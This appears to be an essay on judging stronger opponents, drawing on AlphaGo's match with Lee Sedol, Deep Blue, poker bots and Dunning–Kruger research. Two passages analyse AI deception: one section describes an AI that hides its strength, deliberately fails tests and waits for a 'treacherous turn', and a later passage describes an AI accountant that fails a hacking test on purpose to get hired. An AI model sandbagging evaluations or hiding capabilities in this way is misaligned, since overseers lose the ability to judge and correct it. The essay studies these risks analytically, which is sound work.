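*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival may not be able to respond. Green and Long had earlier discussed an example from 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio. The ability to listen in was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy would probably have resisted an expensive change to its procedures. By contrast, the Americans are said to have kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an electronic warfare programme meant to disrupt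 Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

A strong side can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what it can do but not how. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Some of the evidence for this deception comes from one of the people who ran it, so it may have been less successful than it sounds. But if it worked, the Soviets learned that there was a gap without learning how to close it. If the strong side could do the same in the example with a stake of 1, its chance of winning would stay near 0.95 after it showed its strength, so it would have no reason to hide it.

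Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* suggests that a state can also reveal part of a capability to provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they don't fully understand. Reich's *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (2022) argues that a strong state can prove its strength by deliberately making itself less effective in combat. Similarly, a Go player who offers a new opponent three extra stones gives him some reason to think that she can still win.

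Secrecy also has a military drawback. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, points out that a force can't practise properly with a weapon it never uses in realistic conditions, so the weapon may perform worse than expected when it is needed.

### AI systems that hide strength, and strength that doesn't show

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar argument to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that understands its situation and has goals that conflict with those of its developers. While it is weak, they can correct it or switch it off, so it does best by cooperating. It would stop cooperating only when it was strong enough that they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". He suggested that such an AI might also understate its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming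 anyone too early.

Developers who can switch an AI off have an unusually good way to prepare against it. In terms of the worked example, showing its strength might reduce the AI's chance of winning from 0.95 to almost nothing. Good behaviour is then weak evidence that the AI is friendly or weak, because a hostile AI that was waiting would behave much like a friendly one.

The argument assumes that the AI plans far enough ahead to value a later opportunity over a present one, expects to be stronger later, and is good at hiding. A system that expected its developers to replace it next month would have much less reason to wait. If AI systems become good at hiding gradually, some would probably try it before they could do it well, and people might catch them. Some present systems do behave differently in what looks like a test, although this alone doesn't show that they are hiding strength to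 use later.

Writing about AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Yudkowsky distinguished an AI that hides its strength from one whose strength doesn't show. AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, while human experts expected a stronger player to build a visible lead in territory, which may be why the games looked even to them. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo probably wasn't hiding anything. By contrast, he wrote, a system that had noticed a conflict between its own aims and its programmers' would have a reason to deceive them about how smart it was and to give no sign of trouble until it was almost certain to win. After the fourth game, he acknowledged that the games might instead have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method.

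Appearances can mislead about strength in other contests too. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships looked unimpressive because they stored their missiles inside the hull, although Luttwak judged their technology far superior.

An AI that hides its strength and one whose play simply doesn't reveal it would both mislead someone who only watched them, but testing should be more useful with the second kind. If AlphaGo's moves against Lee didn't reveal its strength, a tester could have given its opponents extra stones until it started losing. An AI that was hiding its strength, and knew what the test was for, could start losing on purpose while the handicap was still small enough for it to win.

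### What a demonstration can prove

An agent can deliberately perform below its ability, as when a grandmaster loses to a beginner on purpose, but not above it. A feat therefore shows only the least that an agent can do. AlphaGo's wins in its first three games against Lee showed that it could beat him on even terms. Yudkowsky pointed out that it might also have been able to win after giving him an extra stone.

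Even the minimum strength shown by a feat depends on how the agent achieved it. A player can win a single game by luck, even against someone much stronger. A system might also have had human help or have seen the answer before. If a tester can rule these out and the system keeps succeeding, she can be confident that it has at least that much ability at the task. A failure is evidence about the system's limits only if it was trying. AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game was informative because, as far as anyone knew, it was trying to win.

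An AI that wanted to make a deal would often have a reason to demonstrate some of its abilities. Suppose it offered to do valuable research in return for something. People would offer little until they had seen that it could do the work, so it would lose the deal if it hid that ability. But it would gain nothing by also showing them abilities they might want to guard against, so they might learn a lot about its skill at research and almost nothing about its skill at deception.

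In other cases, the AI would do better to prove what it can't do. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that people often prefer to deal with someone whose options are limited. A promise is more valuable when the person making it can't break it. A company might prefer a human accountant to a very capable AI because it can be confident that the human couldn't hack its accounts.

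This sort of proof is much harder to give. Suppose the company tests two AI accountants by asking them to break into a copy of its accounts, and both fail. One may be incapable of it, and the other may have failed on purpose so that it would get the job. The incapable one would gladly prove the difference, but it can't do anything in the test that the other couldn't imitate. Unravelling doesn't work here because a capable AI can pretend to be incapable, whereas Milgrom's salesman can't misreport his data.

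The company needs evidence outside the AI's control. Grace notes that people trust one another partly because most can't stop their faces and bodies from showing their feelings, and that they tend to fear and distrust anyone who can. For the accountant, the company could rely on a restriction instead of a test. It could, for instance, give the AI a copy of the accounts and no connection to the originals. This wouldn't show how good the AI was at hacking, but if the restriction held, the company wouldn't need to know.

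## What experts predicted and saw in matches against machines

In January 2016, DeepMind published the complete records of five games between AlphaGo and a professional. AlphaGo had nothing to gain by looking weak in these games. Go experts had six weeks to study them before the program's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, but most still expected Lee to win.

But those games were already more than three months old, and DeepMind had kept improving the program. To predict the result in Seoul, the experts had to judge both how strong AlphaGo had been in October 2015 and how much stronger it would be by March. They seem to have judged its October strength much better than its later improvement.

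### What the October games showed

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo won all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion. Silver (2016), DeepMind's paper on the program, announced the result in *Nature* the following January. No program had beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap before. AlphaGo had also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and it beat three of them most of the time even after giving them four extra stones. The paper claimed that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players".

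Both Fan and Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, had expected Fan to win. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, which reprinted reactions that *Nature* had gathered, Manning said that he couldn't tell from the moves which player was the computer. Older programs would play sensibly for a while and then suddenly stop making sense, but AlphaGo didn't. The main giveaway was that Fan took longer over his moves. Fan said that if nobody had told him he was playing a computer, he might have taken AlphaGo for a slightly strange but very strong human.

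So people could see at once that AlphaGo was strong, but it was harder to say how it compared with players much better than Fan. Kierulf, in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, drew on professional reviews of the games to list AlphaGo's weaknesses. It sometimes followed a standard pattern when the rest of the board called for something else, and it seemed to undervalue the initiative. Fan had made mistakes that Lee was unlikely to repeat, and had also beaten AlphaGo in two of five informal games. Kierulf was confident that this version of AlphaGo was weaker than Lee.

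*Part 4* (2016), from a series of blog posts about the match, quotes other critics. Kang Dongyoon, a top professional, said that AlphaGo made huge mistakes in positions where the correct procedure was standard. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a rival Go program, pointed out that AlphaGo's neural network could carry information across at most 13 points of a board 19 points wide, so it might misjudge one side of the board during a fight on the other. AlphaGo also searched ahead from each position, but it wasn't clear how much this would compensate.

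### Forecasts for the match with Lee

*Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016) reports that Lee at first predicted he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. On the eve of the match, he said the program seemed to work "far more efficiently" than he had thought, and that he might not win by so much.

Others made forecasts too:

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional | Lee would win |
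| Lee Changho, a former world champion | Lee would win "this time" |
| Kang Dongyoon | AlphaGo would win some games but lose the match |
| Kierulf | Lee would lose a game or two but win the match |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program solved draughts | he would bet on Lee |
| Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation | 50 percent each |

Members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 voted in the poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016). Of 113 votes, 80 went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo and 10 to "too close to call". Lee's supporters mostly expected a rout, and 29 of them chose 5–0. The tally now shows 12 votes for the actual score, 4–1 to AlphaGo. But Uberdude counted only seven correct votes when the match ended, so a few people probably voted after they knew the result.

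Forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open came closer to the result. Their combined forecast in *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance on the day before the first game. They probably didn't understand the October games better than the professionals did. They may have put more weight on AlphaGo's progress or on DeepMind's confidence in issuing the challenge, but we can't tell their reasons from the combined forecast. A single match also can't show that 65 percent was a better estimate than 20 percent.

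The British Go Association also published a more accurate judgement in *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. One reviewer had expected the day when a program could beat the best humans to be at least five to ten years away. After going through the games, the reviewer thought it might be imminent, and that the match against Lee "may well be that day".

DeepMind didn't know what would happen either. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the team knew how strong the program had been in October, but not how its current version compared with a player of Lee's level. Internal tests gave them some confidence, but those tests measured AlphaGo against other programs, and Maddison said it was hard to know whether the results were accurate until it played a human. David Silver, who led the research, said before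 the match that he hadn't put any money on AlphaGo.

### The level they saw and the progress they missed

DeepMind had rated the October version at about 3,140, on a scale tied to an unofficial rating list of professionals. Lee's rating on that list was around 3,500. For a difference of 360 points, the Elo formula gives Lee an expected score of 0.89 per game, or about 4.4 wins in five games. If the games were independent, he would win 5–0 or 4–1 about nine times in ten.

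Lee's forecast was therefore accurate for the version of AlphaGo that had played Fan. The professionals judged that version by the quality of its moves and DeepMind rated it by results, and both methods put it well below Lee. The methods aren't fully independent, because both rely on games against the same opponent. But they suggest that the professionals judged AlphaGo about right, and that DeepMind slightly overrated it when its paper claimed the program was already as good as the strongest humans.

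An AlphaGo that still played at its October level would have won four or more of the five games about once in 1,400 matches. But over the winter, DeepMind had enlarged the neural networks and trained them for longer. The program had also learned to evaluate positions from games played by the whole program, instead of games played by one of its weaker components, as in the October version. DeepMind repeated this several times, so each round of training could use games by a better player.

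It is hard to say how much stronger this made AlphaGo. In a chart by Google DeepMind (2017), the version that played Lee has a rating of about 3,740, or 600 points above the October version. But DeepMind used the result in Seoul to calculate that rating, because ratings based only on AlphaGo's games against itself came out unrealistically high. The rating gives AlphaGo an expected score of 0.80 against Lee, which is exactly the share of games it won in the 4–1 match. So the rating isn't separate evidence that AlphaGo deserved to win 4–1.

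Maddison said that Go players had given AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game. If the games are treated as independent, even the higher figure implies a less than 1 percent chance of winning the five-game match. But if AlphaGo had improved a great deal, it would have the advantage in all five games.

Suppose an expert was 80 percent sure that AlphaGo would still win only one game in ten, and thought there was a 20 percent chance that it had improved enough to win eight in ten. In the first case, it would win the match about 0.9 percent of the time, and in the second about 94 percent. The expert should then give it

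0.8 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 0.94 ≈ 0.195,

or nearly 20 percent. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that AlphaGo had improved. Even a perfect reading of the October games would have left the expert with most of the uncertainty.

Some experts recognized at the time that AlphaGo might have improved since its match against Fan. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean national team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo played about as well as it had against Fan, but that nobody could be sure how much it had improved. Kierulf thought the March version would be significantly stronger, but admitted that he couldn't tell what five more months would do. Lee said that AlphaGo must have had many updates since October, but that this "isn't enough time to challenge me".

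People usually estimated the rate of progress from past rates. Schaeffer noted that chess computers started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but needed eight more years to beat the world champion. He acknowledged that AlphaGo might need only a year or two. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had written that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and at this rate might beat the champion in about a decade. AlphaGo used a new method, so older programs' rate of improvement was a poor guide.

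DeepMind had chosen both the opponent and the date, and this was the one public clue to the program's progress, because the company was unlikely to arrange a public match it expected to lose badly. Lee Changho reasoned this way and still picked Lee Sedol to win. Hajin Lee had doubted, in American Go E-Journal, that AlphaGo was strong enough to play the world's best. In the *Nature* round-up, after hearing more about the program, she gave it an even chance. She admitted that when she first heard of the challenge, she had thought DeepMind must have no idea how strong the top player was, but "actually it was I ...".

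Yudkowsky made a different argument, based on the date of the match. DeepMind had set the date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo was just good enough, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had reached Lee's level at exactly that time. He expected a lopsided match one way or the other, and while the first game still seemed in doubt, he wrote that a 3–2 result would surprise him most. His argument was a reason to expect a large gap between the two players, but it couldn't be used to predict which one would be ahead.

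### Watching the first three games

Lee's low opinion of AlphaGo affected how he played. In the first game, he chose an unusual opening. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated in English, thought Lee was trying to reach positions that weren't in AlphaGo's database. AlphaGo had no such database, Redmond explained in the American Go E-Journal, and Lee was the one who ended up in unfamiliar positions. Lee had mostly recovered when AlphaGo made an invasion that clearly surprised him. Redmond had expected the move, and suggested that Lee missed it because he wasn't treating AlphaGo like a top human player.

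Redmond found nothing original in AlphaGo's play that day and called it "just plainly strong". So he could understand at least some of its moves well, but he still couldn't tell that it was winning. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) describes watching the game with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone to some Google executives, and Chouard could see from their smiles that they thought they had won. DeepMind's engineers could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning. Towards the end, Redmond told the audience that the game was still "very close", while Hassabis shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards.

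A viewer of another broadcast recalled that its commentator, the professional Myungwan Kim, worked out who was winning much sooner, so the position may not have been beyond human judgement. Lee, too, said after the game that he had made a mistake early on and had felt burdened by it throughout.

AlphaGo chose moves by its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, which may help explain why the commentators were slow to notice. Suppose an aggressive move would win by 20 points 90 percent of the time, and a quiet one would win by a point and a half 97 percent of the time. AlphaGo would choose the quiet move. Someone who judges the game by counting territory would see its lead shrink and may conclude that the human is catching up, even though the quiet move leaves the human a 3 percent chance of winning instead of 10.

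AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game, when it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's on the right side, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (Regan, 2016) says Redmond thought at first that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, thought it looked like a beginner's move. *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion written during the game, repeats a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at it. Lee took more than 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave this one a probability of about one in 10,000.

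People changed their minds quickly. By the next day, Redmond was calling the game "exquisite". Fan, who had come to Seoul, described the move as strange but beautiful. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) later checked the game with KataGo, a strong engine developed separately from AlphaGo. KataGo would have made one preparatory exchange and then played the same move.

The experts disagreed for longer about where Lee had gone wrong. Around move 150, Kim said Lee had made no real mistakes, except perhaps not starting a fight at the top of the board. Redmond thought Lee had had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) quotes Yoo, who blamed errors Lee made at the end when he was short of time. Lee said he had never felt ahead. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it with a steady advantage late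 in the game, while some human analysts thought Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. Regan asked who could settle the matter, since only AlphaGo was strong enough to check the humans' opinions.

The third game was easier to judge. About 90 minutes in, Regan wrote to colleagues that he thought Lee had already lost, and went to bed. Lee started a complicated fight late in the game but lost, which gave AlphaGo the match.

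### When people expected too much of AlphaGo

After two games, the forecasters who had given AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning the match raised it to 98 percent. This was reasonable, since it needed only one more win. But Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at only 25 percent, which implies about a 9 percent chance for Lee in each game if the games were independent. A few days earlier, Go players had given AlphaGo roughly the same chance against him.

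Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half, until Lee played move 78, in the middle of the board, which professionals named "God's touch". AlphaGo had estimated the chance that he would play it at about one in 10,000. It replied with a mistake and never recovered. DeepMind reported that the program's estimate of its winning chances stayed near 70 percent after this mistake and fell sharply only around move 87. In the first game, DeepMind's team had learned from these estimates who was winning before the commentators knew, but in the fourth game the estimates were wrong for several moves.

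The human commentators were partly wrong as well. They called move 78 brilliant, and Redmond said that it had enabled Lee to win. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that, after a careful review, Redmond became convinced that the move didn't work. A correct reply would have refuted it. Lee had won because AlphaGo made a fatal error, and its developers were still trying to understand why.

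This loss led Yudkowsky to retract part of his essay, in which he had assumed that professionals couldn't spot AlphaGo's mistakes. The 25 percent forecast was less clearly wrong, since events with a 25 percent chance often happen. Together, though, the essay and the forecast suggest that people who had just watched AlphaGo win tended to expect too few mistakes from it.

Song Taegon, a Korean commentator, concluded that Lee had begun to understand how AlphaGo played, and predicted that the fifth game would be much closer. AlphaGo won it after 280 moves, during which commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake to Redmond, and after the game Hassabis called it a "big mistake" in a post that Fortune (2016) quotes. DeepMind's match report suggested that it might have been a creative new move.

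Judging by AlphaGo's later results, the rating list also underrated it. Regan notes that after the match the list placed it second in the world, behind Ke Jie. That ranking depended on five games against one opponent and could not show how much better the next version would be. In *8 years later* (Lee 2024), Lee wrote that he had underestimated AI and had taken the match for a casual experiment.

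### A bug that looked like depth

Garry Kasparov seems to have overestimated Deep Blue in their 1997 match, the opposite of the mistake experts made about move 37. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move that seemed pointless. Kasparov won almost immediately. He and his team then looked into why Deep Blue hadn't played a more natural move, and found that it would also have lost, after a very long sequence. They reportedly concluded that Deep Blue had calculated the whole sequence.

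Years later, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had caused the move. The program had failed to choose a move and had played one at random. Kierulf also mentions that the engineers fixed a bug after the first game.

For that one move, Kasparov was playing something very like Arbital's RandomBlue. In both matches, how people interpreted a strange move depended on what they already believed about the program. Redmond still had some doubts about AlphaGo and thought a good move was a mistake. Kasparov's team saw skill in a meaningless move because they were ready to believe that Deep Blue could see very far ahead.

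Nate Silver suggested that the misreading unsettled Kasparov and helped explain his play in the second game, in which he resigned a position he could have drawn. This is plausible but hard to test, because Kasparov had other reasons to be impressed in the second game.

The final score may also have led people to overrate Deep Blue. It won the match 3½–2½, which corresponds to an advantage of about 60 Elo points. But Regan, who estimates players' strength from the quality of their moves, found that Kasparov played about 200 points below his usual form. If both figures were exact, Deep Blue would have been around 140 points weaker than Kasparov at his normal level. Six games are far too few for that much precision, and too few to show that Deep Blue was the better player, although many people thought the result showed this.

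### Master and Libratus

At the end of 2016, an unknown player calling itself Master began beating top professionals on Asian Go servers. Spectators didn't know who or what it was, so the games were close to a natural experiment in judging strength without a reputation. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo* gives the final record as 60 wins and no defeats. Many observers soon suspected a machine, partly because Master took hardly any rest between games. Gu Li offered a reward to the first person to beat it. In early January 2017, DeepMind confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

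People could recognise from Master's results that it was superhuman, even with little insight into its moves. The games were fast, which probably favoured the machine, but speed alone could not explain 60 losses. The winning margins would have been a weaker guide to its strength. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) quotes a later commentary in which Redmond said that when Master rated its position as winning in those games, it seemed to start "closing up shop".

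Forecasts changed accordingly. A few days after the last game, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a human beating AlphaGo in 2017 at 1 percent (*Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?*, 2017). In April, members of the Go forum that had backed Lee voted on AlphaGo's coming matches against Ke Jie and against a team of Chinese professionals, and 46 of 53 expected it to win both (pookpooi, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, 2017). AlphaGo won both, and no human beat it that year.

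The forum members had not become much better at Go in a year. One of them pointed out that they had had very little information before the match with Lee. In 2017, they knew that AlphaGo had beaten dozens of the world's best players, and they had learned not to assume that it would stop improving. But by then, someone who had never played Go could have predicted the result.

Poker results are harder to interpret because luck decides so many hands. In 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, finished well behind four professionals over 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017, the university's new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against another group of four, two of whom had faced Claudico. Its developers said that betting sites made it a 4–1 underdog, which implies about a 20 percent chance of winning. Libratus won by a margin far too large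 to attribute to luck.

As in Go, the bettors had seen an earlier machine and may have judged it correctly, but they had to guess what its developers had done in the 20 months since. Odds of 4–1 against imply a 20 percent chance of winning, and one result can't show that they were wrong. But AlphaGo also got about 20 percent of the votes in the forum poll, which makes it more likely that people tend to underrate a machine's progress between matches.

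### How fame distorts the record

People remember these matches largely because the results surprised them. Science News' *Year in review* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a year before the match in Seoul, people thought a win for the machine was another ten years away. Matches get less attention when the champion expects to win and does. Kasparov was confident before his first match with Deep Blue, in 1996, and won it 4–2. Claudico lost in 2015, and few people outside poker and AI have heard of it.

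Experts have also overrated machines, especially when predicting many years ahead. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly 40 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

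We can't infer from the famous cases how often experts misjudge machines. Suppose a Go professional had predicted every January from 1998 to 2016 that no program would beat a top player on even terms that year. He would have been right 18 times out of 19, but people would probably remember only the 2016 prediction, which was wrong.

His record would make him look like a better forecaster than he was, though. He could have made the first 18 predictions without looking at any game played by a computer, and he would have had no warning about the nineteenth. In early 2016, the professionals who studied AlphaGo's games could see, as he could not, that it had become a strong professional player and was still weaker than Lee. But they had not seen a game by the version that Lee was about to face.

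## Experiments on judging skill above and below one's own

Go professionals who studied AlphaGo's October games had to judge how well the program had played and guess how much it had improved since. Psychologists can test the first judgment alone by asking people how good a piece of finished work is and comparing their answers with its true score.

### Marking better work than one's own

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, and gave each of them five other students' tests to mark. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and the markers knew this.

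The weak students' marks were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8. The correlation between a student's marks and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. If marks and scores follow a bell curve, a weak student would put two tests in the right order about 62 percent of the time, and a strong one about 73 percent. The weak students could see only a little of the difference between good and bad work.

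The students then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated how they had done. The strong students, who had beaten 89 percent of their peers, raised their estimate from 70 percent to 80 percent. Reading several tests better than their own did not lower the weak students' estimate. They had beaten 10 percent of their peers, but guessed 61 percent before the marking and 65 percent after it, a change small enough to be chance.

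This is close to the situation of a person watching a stronger AI, but the study can't separate two explanations for the weak students' bad marking. The weak students had answered about 9 questions correctly and the strong ones about 16, while the average test had 13 correct answers, so most of the tests were better than the weak students' own and worse than the strong students'. The weak students may have marked badly because the work was above their level, or because they would have marked any work badly.

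Dunning later tested how well people judge work that is better than almost everyone's. In an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, he described giving people logic tests that other students had completed and asking how many of the 20 answers were right. People recognised a very poor test, with perhaps four right answers, but they thought a perfect test had only 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help. They agreed on who the worst performers were, but not on who the best were.

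Dunning's explanation is that when someone sees a correct answer that differs from their own, they think it is wrong. A small model shows how much this could explain. Suppose a marker gives a point whenever an answer matches the one he would have chosen. He knows a share a of the answers, the test-taker knows a share t, and each question has five options, as in the grammar test. If they make their mistakes independently and at random,

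expected mark = 20 × [a·t + (1 − a)(1 − t)/4].

The second term covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option. For a marker who knows 13 of the 20 answers, a is 0.65:

| True score out of 20 | Expected mark |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 |
| 18 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 13.0 |

The first and last rows match what Dunning described, but this is partly luck, because he didn't give the markers' own scores or the sample size. Real markers probably allow for their own mistakes, so they wouldn't underrate average tests as badly as the markers in the model do.

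Better tests still get higher marks in this model, but the differences shrink. A true difference of two questions between the best tests becomes about one. The marker could rank other people correctly, given enough tests, and still greatly underestimate how far apart they are. He would also give his own test 20 out of 20, because he agrees with all of his own answers, and so would put himself above somebody with a perfect score.

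People are most likely to trust their own answers when they have a consistent method, even a bad one. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a logic task in which 140 students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of those who treated every problem the same way, 28 got all ten right and 8 got all ten wrong. The first group thought they had solved 8.9 problems on average, and the second group 8.3. Go professionals also had consistent methods when they saw move 37, including a rule about the fifth line that had served them well for years.

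Asking more people may not help. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of this work, concludes that most people fail to recognise genius in others, and that relying on the wisdom of crowds can mislead an organisation when too few of its members can identify the best idea. If everyone makes the same kind of error, averaging their opinions does not remove it.

There is less evidence for this failure to recognise the best than its fame suggests. Dunning has called it the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Among publications from 2015 onwards, Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists the review, but no paper with that name and none whose title mentions chess. An experiment in which chess players judged the games of much stronger players would be more relevant here than a logic test, because chess ratings would measure how much stronger those players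 were.

### Which results survive the statistical objections

The Dunning–Kruger effect usually means something slightly different, that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. On the grammar test, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 61st, while those in the top quarter scored at the 89th and placed themselves at the 70th.

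Critics reply that guesses with no connection to skill would produce much the same pattern. An essay published by Fortune (2023) gives the example of purely random guesses. Test-takers in each quarter of the scores would then place themselves at the 50th percentile on average. People in the bottom quarter actually average the 12.5th percentile, so they would seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 points.

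The grammar students' guesses averaged 68 rather than 50, because most of them thought they were above average. If all 84 had guessed 68, the bottom quarter would have overrated itself by 58 points and the top quarter would have underrated itself by 21. The actual errors were 51 and 19. So the famous pattern is roughly what one would expect if students at every skill level knew very little about their rank and thought well of themselves.

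Dunning replies that this only restates the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why people's opinions of their skill are so weakly related to their actual skill. One suggested explanation was that a single test measures skill unreliably, but the results hardly changed when he and his colleagues corrected for this.

He also argues that the effect appears when people estimate their own scores, which doesn't require knowing anything about their peers. The weakest grammar students thought they had 12.9 answers right but had 9.2, while the strongest thought they had 16.9 and had 16.4. Imperfect guessing and general optimism could produce both errors, which makes this evidence less decisive. The whole group overestimated its scores by an average of 1.9 questions, so the weakest students' error was 1.8 above the average and the strongest students' was 1.4 below it.

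Other results suggest that weak performers have some insight into their own ability. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that on tasks that felt difficult, everyone rated themselves lower, so the best performers became the least accurate. Dunning objects that Burson and her colleagues mostly used trivia questions, where people can tell that they don't know the answer. The critic in Fortune describes a science test on which students marked each answer as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". The unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their own competence.

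Two of the 1999 results are much harder to dismiss as regression to the mean. The first comes from the marking experiment, in which Kruger and Dunning sorted students by their own test scores and then measured how accurately they marked other people's tests. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why high and low scorers would differ in how well they marked. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and it was based on 36 students.

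The second result comes from the card task. Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the 140 students a short lesson in solving such problems, then asked everyone to reconsider their answers. Among the students who had the lesson, the weakest lowered their estimates of their test performance by 19 percentile points. Because the lesson was assigned at random, it probably caused the change. In *David Dunning*, Dunning complained to Powell that critics concentrate on the first two studies in the paper. Both of the results described here come from the other two.

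In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with far larger samples and compared statistical models of how people assess themselves. A model in which weak performers were worse at recognising their own correct answers fitted the data better than one in which everyone was equally good at it, though the second model could also reproduce much of the pattern.

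People with less skill are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they improve when somebody teaches them the skill. This finding still holds, and it matters most for judging a stronger opponent. But no short lesson can make a human as good at chess as a modern engine.

### Knowing the ratings and still expecting to win

To estimate a gap, a player has to know her own strength as well as her opponent's. Even chess players, who have public ratings based on their results, tend to think they are stronger than their ratings indicate. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had been playing in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. The players put their true strength 89 Elo points above their ratings.

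According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60 percent of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high. A rating can lag behind a player who is improving, so some who thought theirs was too low might have been right. But a year later, only 11.3 percent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were accurate.

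An error of 89 points matters a lot in a close contest. Heck told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that he wouldn't feel good about playing someone 89 points above him. By the Elo formula, a player should expect 24 percent of the points against an opponent 200 points stronger. If she overrates herself by 89 points, she will expect 35 percent. But against an opponent 800 points stronger, the same error raises her expectation only from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. People who overrate themselves this much could still see that they would lose to a vastly stronger machine, if they knew its rating.

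In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) asked members of a local bridge club to predict their results before each session over two months. The players knew how good they were relative to the other members and remembered their past results without bias. They still predicted scores that were too high, even with feedback after each session, and the weaker players were furthest off. Simons suggests that in some cases the Dunning–Kruger effect reflects optimism about the next game rather than ignorance of one's level. A person could likewise judge an AI's strength correctly and still expect to get lucky against it this time.

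Without ratings or a visible score, competitors may not realise that they have lost. Dunning's 2011 chapter reports a college debating tournament where the weakest quarter of students thought they were winning nearly 60 percent of their early rounds but were actually winning 22 percent. They had heard every word their opponents spoke and had prepared for the same motions. Regression to the mean could also explain part of this gap. Whatever the cause, these students mistook nearly half of their defeats for wins, whereas Go players who resign know they have lost.

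Sanchez and Dunning (2018) found that complete beginners at a new task weren't overconfident, but became so after a little experience.

### Judging AI systems

Experiments on judging skill above and below one's own have so far concerned people judging people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared how people judge human and AI teammates. The researchers paid 203 American workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or a language model. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human teammates on each topic, so any difference in the estimates would come from whether the teammate was labelled as human or AI.

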